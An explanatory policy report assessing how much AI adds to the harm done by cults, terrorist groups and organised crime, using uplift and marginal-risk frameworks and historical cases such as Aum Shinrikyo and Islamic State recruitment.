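# Whether AI adds to the harm done by cults, terrorist movements and organised crime

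## What it means to say that AI adds to a group's harm

Cults, terrorist movements and organised crime groups recruit followers, deceive victims, extort money and sometimes kill. They did all of this before language models existed. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and hold conversations. Members of such groups can now use them like everybody else, and researchers disagree about how much that changes.

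One side holds that these groups do not need AI to do harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, makes roughly this case. It argues that guns, vehicles and ordinary bombs work, that most propaganda fails, and that software cannot replace the trust, money and experience needed for a complicated attack. CSIS expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

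The other side holds that cheap, skilled help changes what people can do. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, argued this in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. It said that a handful of committed people with a laptop can now assemble capabilities that until recently required an intelligence service. Even a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may help someone refine the case for a target or overcome hesitation, and these small nudges add up over a long exchange.

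The two sides disagree mostly about how much AI adds to the harm. CSIS also expects low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, and Tech Against Terrorism accepts nearly all of the sceptics' argument, based on earlier technologies, that terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools.

The usual word for that amount is uplift, which means how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI system than without it. The baseline is what they could do by other means, such as a search engine, a manual or hired labour. The Combating Terrorism Center article uses a narrower baseline, which is what someone could put together from public sources with a web search. That baseline suits a question about explosives but suits one about fraud less well, because a fraud ring without a language model would probably hire people to write the messages.

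Developers try to limit harmful uplift with safeguards, which are training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harm. People can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, so the developer can see who is using it and cut them off. An open-weight model is a published file that nobody can recall. Anyone can download it, run it, alter it and try to remove its safeguards.

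Organised use, meaning use of AI that a group directs, also differs from use by a lone actor, who plans or commits violence without direction from a group. Lone actors often act after radicalisation, the process in which a person comes to accept or support violence for a cause. Groups and lone actors have different baselines. An established movement may already have translators, money and members who have built bombs before, while an isolated teenager may have a search engine and nobody to ask. The same model could add a good deal to what the teenager can do and very little to what the movement can do, so evidence about lone actors is weak evidence about groups, and vice versa.

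### Expected harm, with AI and without it

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, borrow a formula that risk analysts in other fields have long used. In plain words it reads:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Added harm is then a subtraction:

added harm = expected harm in the world with AI − expected harm in the world without it

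An estimate of harm in the world with AI has to include everyone's use of it. If banks, platforms and police also use AI, their gains reduce the group's chance of success or the damage it does.

AI can increase each factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift", a rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift", and the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims "target uplift". Because the factors multiply, moderate increases can compound. For example, doubling both the number of attempts and the chance of success quadruples the expected harm.

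The paper applied the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, after splitting attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised estimated harm above a baseline with little or no AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The figures are estimates, supplied by nine security experts for one scenario and by language models playing the part of experts for the others, and the paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The experts also differed far more over quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than over chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. This disagreement still makes it hard to forecast harm from a test of a model, because a test can show that a task has become easier but not how many people will try it.

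*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models novices trying to make a dangerous pathogen, with their chance of success depending on how much time they invest. It defines uplift as the difference between the yearly risk with and without an AI assistant. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, which keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out anybody who tries only because the assistant has made the project look feasible. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a related objection to the whole method, arguing that if an attack becomes very profitable, the number of attempts may soar, and defenders will then react. Estimating the factors one by one can miss how they affect each other.

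The harm AI adds should also be reported as the difference between the harm with AI and the harm without it, not as a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A large percentage rise in something very rare may add less harm than a small percentage rise in something common.

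### The marginal risk framework

This way of asking the question entered the AI debate through an argument about open-weight models. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that the critical question was the "marginal risk" of such models, meaning the risk they add, whether large or small, relative to closed models or existing technologies. The idea is older than the AI debate. European transport regulators, for instance, already require that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

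*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The fourth step is to present evidence that open models add to that risk. The analyst then considers how easily defenders could respond, including by using AI, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

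They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They cautioned that an incomplete study may be sound in what it covers but does not by itself show added risk.

They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had "fuzzers", programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, and defenders could use the new models too. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and far more capable ones have appeared since. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people could now adapt an open image model to produce pictures of a particular person, and once they shared the adapted model, others needed little skill to use it.

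The framework does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It was also built for decisions about releasing a model, whereas this report is about groups. Its question can be applied to a group with little change, by asking what the group does with AI that it would not otherwise have done.

### An invented recruitment drive

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose a group contacts 10,000 people and 1% of them, or 100 people, reply. If 10% of those who reply come to a meeting, ten people attend, and if 10% of those attendees join, the group gains one recruit.

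Now a language model writes and sends the messages, and the group contacts 100,000 people. If every rate stays the same, 1,000 reply, 100 come and ten join instead of one, so AI has added nine recruits.

But suppose the group has only one room and one persuasive speaker, so it can host only ten people at its meetings. Then 1,000 people reply, 100 would like to come, ten get in, and one joins. The group has made ten times as many contacts and still gained only one recruit, though it might do slightly better by picking the likeliest of the 100 candidates. In the formula, attempts rose tenfold while the chance of success per contact fell from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

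The meeting is a bottleneck, the step that limits a group's results, so making other steps easier changes little. Rodriguez and colleagues, as described by Murray and colleagues, count any step that takes at least 10% of a cyberattack's total resources as a bottleneck, then measure how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. For propaganda, the bottleneck is often distribution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that distribution often costs more than producing the content, so AI that writes for almost nothing may save a propagandist little.

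Much of the dispute is about which step most limits the harm a group can do, and whether AI helps with that step. Suppose a group recruits through a speaker at meetings that hold ten people. A model that only writes the first message to potential recruits doesn't change that limit, but a chatbot that could do the speaker's work, hold a thousand conversations at once and bring people to the point of joining would remove it. CSIS regards chatbots that act as recruiter, mentor or confidant as a real possibility, while warning that most isolated people never become terrorists. Whether ten new members lead to more harm than one also depends on what the group does with them.

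### Where the comparison goes wrong

Four errors recur in arguments about added harm, and the invented group can illustrate all of them.

The wrong baseline can make AI's contribution look too large or too small. If an analyst compares the group with people who have no tools, every message the model writes looks like uplift. If the analyst compares this year's model with last year's, uplift can almost disappear. Suppose a group used to gain one recruit, and each yearly model brings it one more than the previous model did. Each comparison shows an increase of only one, but after nine releases the group gains ten recruits. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem in the safety policies of AI developers, who do not consistently state whether they are comparing with a world before modern AI or with models already on the market.

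The choice of baseline has practical consequences. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these policies allow a company to relax its own safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI justify this by arguing that the total risk would hardly change. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can verify this, and point out that total risk may well grow with the number of people who can access a poorly protected model. *Marginal Risk is BS*, another LessWrong post, attacks the concept of marginal risk itself as an excuse for unacceptable risks. That seems too strong, because the problem is a baseline that moves with competitors' releases.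 The sensible baseline for judging how AI has affected cults, terrorism and crime is the same group without any language model. However, good comparisons remain scarce. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

Evidence that a group uses AI does not prove that AI adds to its harm. If police seized the invented group's computers, they would find 100,000 messages written by a language model, but with the small meeting room the group would still have gained only one recruit, as before. Bengio and colleagues report strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI in their cyber operations, but call it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause is hard to establish. A lack of recorded use also proves little,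 because victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it, and an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no log with any company.

Substitution is easier to overlook. Suppose the group had a larger hall and had always paid people to send its 100,000 messages. If it gained ten recruits a year before the model and still gains ten now, the model has added none, even though it writes every message. But substitution is seldom completely neutral, because the group can spend the saved wages on something else. CSIS gives the example of synthetic newsreaders that replace human presenters in extremist videos. The audience may see much the same bulletin, but the people who make it become harder to identify and arrest. The bulletin is not new harm, but the replacement still has an effect that an analyst needs to count.

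The calculation so far leaves out what defenders gain from AI. Suppose the group again has its larger hall, and AI raises its contacts from 10,000, which brought in one recruit, to 100,000. If the messaging platform uses AI to block half of those contacts, five people join, and AI has added four recruits instead of nine. If it blocks 95%, the group averages half a recruit, which is fewer than it had without AI, so the added harm is negative. Only defenders' gains from AI count here. An old spam filter that catches machine-written messages as readily as human ones is excluded because it would exist with or without AI. CSIS expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism as well as terrorists, often with substantial harm to privacy and civil liberties. The formula would include that harm only if someone chose to count it as damage.

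The evidence on how much difference AI makes includes what such groups achieved without it and what happened with earlier technologies. It also includes experiments on persuasion and tests that compare models with a web search. The rest comes from interviews with former members of Boko Haram, company and police records, and case records of plots, cults and individual chatbot users.

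## What cults and terrorist movements achieve without AI

In 1979 more than a thousand people agreed to attend the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area. The press called the church's members "Moonies", after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, and accused the church of brainwashing them. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced their new faith.

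Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed the people who attended the workshops. She reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book on the study, reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. At that rate, the church had to fill 25 workshop places for every member it kept. Those who attended were already unusually promising recruits, since they had listened to a recruiter and volunteered for a workshop.

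The church stayed small as a result. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, many indignant listeners complained to the station, because many people believed it had tens of thousands. Barker's earlier survey of the research, *Religious Movements* (1986), estimated that the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, though 30,000 or more may have passed through it during the 1970s. Few of the new religions of that period had more than a few thousand members, and many never reached a hundred.

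An American study from about the same time, Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), found almost the same rate. It followed 104 people through the church's 21-day workshop programme. Of these, 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late, but they believed no more of the doctrine and felt no closer to the group. Only about nine people joined, so this comparison is fragile, but it fits what other researchers found about why people join.

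These figures are strong evidence against the popular idea of brainwashing, in which a cult's techniques overwhelm almost anyone exposed to them. Barker concluded that the church's methods were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". Opponents of cults have replied that a 4% yield is remarkable. Only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward, and they then went home to their jobs and families, while the Moonies became full-time missionaries. Opponents can fairly say that the church was good at recruiting, but that is a much weaker claim than brainwashing.

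The studies cover one church, and a low average could hide a powerful effect on a few vulnerable people. Some sociologists think coercive control matters more for keeping members than for recruiting them, and counting workshop guests is a poor way to test that. Barker's opponents called her an apologist, partly because a member of the church had first suggested the study. But she insisted on independent funding and a full list of British members before she began, and Galanter's similar result makes it harder to attribute her figures to bias.

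### Joining through friends

The best-known account of how people join such groups is *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), which describes the same church in its first years in America. Lofland and Stark observed the church from early 1962 to mid-1963 and disguised its name. A Korean missionary, whom they called Miss Lee, had arrived in 1959 and gained five committed converts in two years. By mid-1963 there were 15 more.

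Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion, each of which narrows the pool of potential converts. A person feels lasting tension in their life, tends to look for religious answers, and has become a seeker, dissatisfied with the established churches. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a failed degree, a lost job or a move to a new town. They form an emotional bond with at least one member. Their ties outside the group are weak, or their friends and family don't know what is happening. Finally, they spend time with members every day.

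People often formed bonds with members before they believed the group's message. Miss Lee herself had moved into the founder's house in Korea while she still disagreed with his message. Lofland and Stark described the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Ties to people outside the group could be just as strong an influence against joining. One newly married student was close to joining, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he tearfully announced that he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true.

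The seventh condition, daily contact, got people who agreed with the group to work for it. Miss Lee's first five converts in America professed belief for many months without giving up much. They committed themselves only after she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from two of the others. The group learned from this and put most of its effort into getting sympathisers to move into its communal houses.

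Later researchers have criticised the full model. It rests on a single group, with complete information on only 15 converts. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested it on an American Buddhist movement and found little support for the seven conditions taken together. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies and rejected several of the conditions or found them only in some kinds of group. The two best-supported conditions were emotional bonds with members and intensive contact with them, both of which take a great deal of a recruiter's time.

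A group that recruits poorly can still do terrible harm to its members. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown, the settlement his People's Temple had built in Guyana. Nearly 300 of the victims were under 17, and guards shot several people as they tried to escape, so the deaths were only partly a "mass suicide". Jones had led the group since 1953 and had rehearsed the deaths with his followers several times. The deaths were possible because he had spent years building up control over an isolated community.

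### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had most of the resources that other violent groups lack. It began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 4,000 by 1989 and 10,000 by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) gives a total of about 50,000 members, most of them in Russia, and assets worth more than $1 billion. The cult also had doctors, scientists, about two dozen properties in Japan and roughly five years to develop weapons.

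Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election in 1990 and won hardly any votes. The humiliation seems to have persuaded its leader, Shoko Asahara, to try to start the apocalypse he had been preparing his followers to survive. Some of the cult's later projects were fantasy. Members searched Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia for plans for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium.

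The cult's biological weapons programme was more serious, and Bleek calls it the most extensive known programme run by a non-state group. Between 1990 and 1995, members repeatedly released material in and around Tokyo, including near parliament and the Imperial Palace, hoping to cause mass casualties. As far as anyone knows, it harmed nobody, including members who exposed themselves by accident. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

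According to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, the cult killed eight people and injured 140 with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 and injured more than 5,800. (Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan* gives 14 dead.) Cult members had also strangled a follower who wanted to leave, and murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

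Despite its money and staff, the cult killed twenty-one people in two attacks, far fewer than it was aiming for. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) offers the best evidence on why it fell short, drawing on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the biological programme had so many weaknesses that fixing any one of them would not have saved it.

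One weakness of the cult's biological programme was a lack of practical skill. Its head had done doctoral work on viruses but had little experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Richard Danzig said when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) first published the study, according to the think tank's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig thought chemical weapons depended less on that feel and more on ordinary training, which fits the fact that only the cult's chemical attacks killed anyone.

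Secrecy also greatly hindered the cult. It avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace its purchases. After the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not seriously resume work on biological weapons until 1992. Yet it often failed to hide its work. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from one release, the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

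Asahara's management was also erratic, and his followers moved from one scheme to the next without solving the technical problems of the last. It is hard to generalise from Aum because some of its failures came from the difficulty of the task and others from bungling that a more disciplined group might avoid. A knowledgeable adviser could have caught some of the bungling. A language model would have done so only if Asahara's followers had asked it the right questions and believed the answers, and the record does not show whether they would have.

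### Terrorist movements and their missing recruits

Islamic State recruited far more people than any cult in this section. In 2017 United Nations officials estimated that more than 40,000 people from about 110 countries had travelled to join armed groups in Syria and Iraq, chiefly Islamic State. It recruited through social media, videos and human recruiters, and offered a territory that people could move to, years before capable chatbots existed. Any claim that AI will let terrorists recruit across borders has to be judged against that baseline.

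Even so, 40,000 is about one in every 45,000 of the world's Muslims. In *The Missing Martyrs*, written before Islamic State's rise and updated in 2019, the sociologist Charles Kurzman (2011) asked why so few Muslims became terrorists. Deseret News' *Why are there so few Muslim terrorists* reports his estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 Muslims had answered the call of Islamist terrorist leaders. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, describes a higher assumption of 100,000 participants over 25 years, which would still be only one in 10,000 of a population of a billion.

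The comparison with all Muslims makes recruitment look less successful than it would to a recruiter, because most Muslims never had any sympathy for these movements. But Kurzman also used surveys, election results and interviews to show that many young Muslims were angry about Western support for local dictators, and that revolutionary groups still failed to win them over. Terrorists complained about this failure on their own websites, he told The Christian Century in *The missing martyrs*.

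Lack of means cannot explain why so few people carry out attacks. Kurzman opens his book with Mohammad Taheri-Azar, a recent graduate who drove a rental car into a crowded plaza at the University of North Carolina in 2006, intending to kill as many students as he could. Nobody died. Anyone with a driving licence could have tried the same thing, but hardly anyone did. Such attacks are limited by the number of people willing to carry them out. Kurzman also accepts that a very small number of committed killers can do enormous damage, so even a modest rise in recruits could matter.

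Terrorist movements seem to turn sympathisers into members much as cults do, through personal ties. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former intelligence officer, collected biographies of about 500 al-Qaeda members, according to a document posted by the American Civil Liberties Union. In *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004) he argued that most recruits had joined through friends or relatives, and that the friendship often came before the commitment to violence. Biographies of known terrorists cannot show how many people had a friend in al-Qaeda and didn't join. Still, research on a Californian religious commune points to the same mechanism.

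### What the internet changed

The internet's effect on terrorism is a rough guide to how much a new source of information and contact can help terrorists. By the late 2010s, the internet had clearly changed how people radicalise. Among people convicted of terrorism-related offences in England and Wales and sentenced between 2019 and 2021, 59% had radicalised mainly or entirely online (Kenyon and colleagues, 2022, cited in Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, 2025, *Identifying distinct types of internet use*).

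Bournemouth University describes a study of official risk assessments of 437 people in England and Wales. The study found that those recruited purely online were less likely to commit violent attacks, and less committed to the cause, than those recruited in person. Nottingham Trent University's *Study shows radicalisation is now more likely to take place online* (2022) adds that internet plots were more likely to fail.

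This does not prove that meeting other extremists makes a person more dangerous. Less committed people may never meet anyone, and the police may find online plotters easier to catch. Since the Terrorism Act 2006, people can also be convicted for spreading terrorist material, so those convicted include many who never planned an attack.

Schumann and colleagues separated the uses of the internet, which earlier studies had tended to lump together. They took 377 convicted people with some online activity connected to their radicalisation or attack planning. Of these, 109 had planned or carried out an attack, and 78 of those attacks were stopped. The researchers then compared three patterns of use:

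| Main use of the internet | Share who had planned or carried out an attack |
|---|---|
| Learning about targets or attack methods, usually with ideology as well | 86% |
| Reading about ideology or extremist groups only | 30% |
| Posting propaganda or talking to fellow extremists | 21% |

The differences are large, but they may not mean that practical information matters much more than propaganda. Much of the link probably exists because people who have already decided to attack then look up methods and targets. The first group also had only 33 people. The last group included everyone who posted or chatted, even the 48 who had also looked for tactical information. Everyone in the study had been convicted, so it cannot show how many people read the same material and did nothing.

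The people who had looked up tactical information scored higher on capability than those who posted and chatted, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale that prison psychologists and probation officers used. The difference from people who only read about ideology was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that looking up information online is associated with greater practical ability. The three groups had similar scores for commitment to extremism and readiness to use violence.

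Other work is consistent with this but doesn't settle it. Schumann and colleagues cite Gill and colleagues (2017), who found that people behind more sophisticated attacks had more often researched weapons online. Again, ambitious attackers may simply do more research. Schumann and colleagues also stress that online and offline influences mix. For example, some recruits watched execution videos together, crowded round one phone.

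Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026) take a less reassuring view in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They argue that over the past 25 years the internet has shortened the time between radicalisation and action. They give examples rather than measured durations, so the size of the change is unclear. They also accept that people often need encouragement from someone else to join a group and act for it. One of their examples, a young man accused of planning to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna, had downloaded bomb instructions from an Islamic State website, so such instructions were available without AI.

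### Which limits advice could ease

In this record, cults and terrorist movements are repeatedly held back by a lack of practical skill, money, secrecy, trust and committed people. Text and advice could ease some of these shortages more than others.

Practical skill is the most obvious thing AI could add, but only part of it can be written down. A model can explain, plan and help someone find a mistake. Good advice might also help them gain experience faster, but it cannot replace that experience, which Aum's biologists lacked. An attack with a car takes so little skill that better advice would add little.

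AI can more easily help a group raise money if the group does so by writing to people. Aum sold books and courses and collected donations, and a model could have drafted much of the sales material. Organised romance scams have even more to gain, because they employ large numbers of people to type messages. But Aum was wealthy and still failed to produce a working biological weapon, so lack of money did not hold that programme back.

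AI could make it easier or harder for a group to keep its plans secret. Any specialist the group consults might talk, and a model that answers the same questions lets the group consult fewer people. But a question to a company's chatbot can leave a record, and the group still has to buy equipment, rent buildings and avoid complaints from neighbours.

It is harder to see how AI could supply trust. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its attacks and murders, and each crime made it harder for them to leave because they were all implicated. Terrorist recruits often have a friend or cousin who can vouch for them. A well-written message doesn't bind members through shared guilt or vouch for a recruit, and once anyone can produce one, groups may rely even more on personal introductions.

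The remaining resource is committed people, the scarcest in almost every case here. AI-written text can help a group find more seekers and keep up more first conversations, but the Unification Church lost most of its prospects after they had come to a workshop. Friendship and daily contact were the steps that held up best in later research. A chatbot that people came to regard as a friend might supply some of that, though it could not move into their house as Miss Lee did.

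## What earlier technologies suggest about violent groups and AI

Aum Shinrikyo spent years on unconventional weapons, but most violent groups prefer everyday technology. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, discovered the Memopark, a Swiss clockwork timer designed to remind motorists when their parking was about to run out. It was cheap and reliable, and the IRA used it in many of its bombs.

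Sceptics about AI and terrorism build their case on examples like this one. They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal. A tree can be food, a lookout or a refuge, depending on which animal uses it. A tool's affordances are what a particular person or group can do with it, whatever its designers intended. Some stay hidden until somebody finds them, as with the parking timer. Others are false because the tool only appears to help, as when a language model confidently gives wrong instructions.

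Whether a group uses what a technology makes possible also depends on the group. According to Baele and Brace's *AI Extremism* (2024), the two main influences are the group's norms and values and its more or less careful weighing of benefits, drawbacks and risks. A long list of things terrorists could do with AI is therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

### Criteria for a terrorist's tool

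The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed a checklist of what attracts terrorists to a weapon, with the acronym MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin has a similar list for new technologies in general. According to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, she expects violent groups to adopt technologies that are cheap, portable, simple, easy to hide and sold to the public, and often to combine several that reinforce each other. The paper applies her theory to the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. He scouted the street with smart glasses, used peer-to-peer rental services and drove an electric truck into the crowd.

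The two lists overlap a good deal, and the sceptics sort their criteria into three questions:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Capability: what can the tool do? | Multi-purpose, reliable, mature, portable, concealable, customisable |
| Availability: how easily can the group get it and use it? | Obtainable, accessible, cheap, uncomplicated, undetectable, safe |
| Effect: what does using it achieve? | Destructive, effective, enjoyable |

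The sceptics accept that language models speed up research, translation and propaganda. But terrorists could already study a target from a laptop, and a model that invents facts may mislead them. The sceptics see little evidence that anyone has used a chatbot's answers to develop a new kind of weapon. When terrorists innovate, they mostly find new uses for common objects.

Language models are very widely available, since many are free and anybody who can type can use one. The main barrier is internet access. In 2025 only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique were online, and both countries face serious terrorist violence.

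Sceptics most doubt that using AI will have much effect, especially in propaganda. Researchers have largely abandoned the "magic bullet" theory that media messages go straight into the minds of a passive audience. People ignore most messages, interpret the rest through what they already believe, and talk them over with friends. Attention also becomes scarce when information is abundant, as the economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971. If AI lets everybody publish more, a terrorist group's videos will face more competition, and making ten times as many may bring in hardly any more viewers.

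This argument is stronger for videos than for chatbots. Someone who has been talking to a chatbot for an hour is already giving it their attention, so the amount of competing material matters less.

Nobody has properly tested either checklist as a guide to which tools terrorists adopt, so it is also unclear how far to trust them. Clarke and Newman's companion checklist for targets, EVIL DONE, has not done especially well. Slocombe and Monaghan, writing for the British research centre CREST, found that researchers had hardly evaluated it in nearly two decades, and that the results they did get tended to differ from its predictions. ProtectUK, the British police's counterterrorism advice site, describes a test on a fairly small number of attacks in Great Britain in which only some of the components helped explain which targets appealed to attackers. The criteria for tools may hold up better,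 but so far they are mostly a plausible description of past choices.

### The cyberterrorism that never came

The sceptics' most useful precedent is cyberterrorism, a threat that failed to appear. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might one day cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes. By May 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. In the meantime, terrorists had killed people with knives and vehicles, and some had broadcast their attacks live on social media, so analysts' concerns about livestreaming proved much more useful than concerns about cyberweapons.

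False alarms also do harm, because they divert government money and attention from real threats, and fear can lead to bad decisions. The idea that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

The absence of cyberterrorism is less reassuring than it looks. Terrorists may have avoided cyberattacks partly because they had few skilled hackers and found bombs easier, and language models could reduce that shortage of skill. Terrorists have also been quick to adopt new media, from newspapers in the nineteenth century to television and then social media. Language models can write, translate and hold a conversation, so this record suggests that terrorists will use them early for propaganda and recruitment, and later, if at all, for new weapons.

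### What a movement can lose by using AI

A tool can also damage a group's reputation. Baele and Brace list four attractions of AI for extremist propagandists: more material, a wider reach, less labour and new ideas. They also list three drawbacks. One is lower quality, which they expect to disappear as models improve. The other two concern the movement's standing with its own followers.

Using AI can create two problems for a violent group. One, called the "legitimacy hazard", is that a preacher may lose the authority to issue rulings if followers discover that a machine wrote them. The other, called "authenticity depletion", is that a group publishes so much synthetic material that it comes to look hollow, even to people who care little about credentials. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Both should hurt a movement that depends on religious scholarship more than they hurt an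 anonymous forum where nobody has credentials to lose.

There is some evidence that jihadists experience these drawbacks. In Asia Times, the terrorism researcher Sara Harmouch describes a debate on al-Qaeda-linked channels about using AI for religious research, in which some users called the practice a sign of ignorance. Islamic State supporters had a similar argument after the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, when one of them circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Some asked whether Muslims could use tools that unbelievers had built from their own data. According to Broekaert and Clarke, supporters blurred the presenter's face in later videos, apparently to respect a prohibition on depicting living beings.

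In June 2025 *Voice of Khorasan*, the magazine of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, called AI a personal religious duty for every believer. The publisher soon retracted the claim, possibly because other jihadists had ridiculed it.

None of these objections stopped the activity. Supporters blurred the face and made more bulletins. The magazine withdrew the word "duty" but left the rest of its advice, and covered AI again in the next issue. Baele and Brace had expected such compromises. They thought a group like Islamic State would leave doctrine and poetry to humans and use AI for supporters' accounts and less important magazines, and that a group losing ground would take more risks.

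The drawbacks of AI-written propaganda for a violent group also depend partly on whether anyone notices that AI wrote it. In 2022 Baele and a colleague adapted GPT-3, an early language model, to imitate the writing of several extremist movements, and academic experts on such texts could not tell the imitations from the originals. Members of a movement might be better than academics at spotting a fake. But if they usually can't spot one either, fear of exposure will deter few propagandists.

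### Why criminals seem to have moved faster

In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025), Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counterterrorism directorate, tried to explain why terrorists had adopted AI more slowly than many governments had feared. He found scattered experiments. The AI newsreaders of 2024, for example, had not become a regular method. He saw little evidence that AI had produced a surge of terrorist material or made it resonate more with its audience. In the public cases of attack planning, AI did not seem to give attackers help they would have struggled to get elsewhere.

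Organised criminals had adopted AI faster than terrorists. They were using deepfakes and AI-written messages to defraud people, generating sexual images of children, and buying and selling models without safeguards. Since both groups break the law and hide from the police, Wells used the comparison to test some explanations for why terrorists had been slower.

A lack of skill or money seemed unlikely to explain why terrorist groups had used AI less than criminals had, because many AI tools are free and easy to use. Content moderation was not a good explanation either, because platforms would have to be catching AI-made propaganda while missing large amounts of the ordinary kind. Ageing leaders and rigid hierarchies might hold back a group like al-Qaeda, but long-established criminal hierarchies had adopted AI. The remaining explanations were ideology, which hardly constrains criminals, and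 a lack of need. Groups in the countries that suffer most from terrorism may find that their existing methods work well enough.

Ideology is a doubtful explanation for why some violent movements use AI more than others. Research cited by Broekaert and Clarke suggests that jihadists generally regard technology as morally neutral, whoever developed it, while violent white supremacists distrust technology companies. Yet Wells found that AI-made propaganda was more widespread on the far right than among jihadists, the opposite of what one would expect from those attitudes.

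A simpler explanation is that AI helps criminals with the work that earns them money. Fraudsters make money by sending messages, so cheaper and more convincing messages can bring in more money almost at once. Terrorist groups can also produce messages more cheaply, but they still have to find people willing to fight. If so, criminals adopted AI sooner because it eased their main constraint, regardless of what either group believed.

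The gap may also be narrower than Wells suggests. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption to cybercrime. AI mostly helped people who could already program. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. They also valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, rather like the converts who joined a religion through their friends. The main exceptions were activities that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

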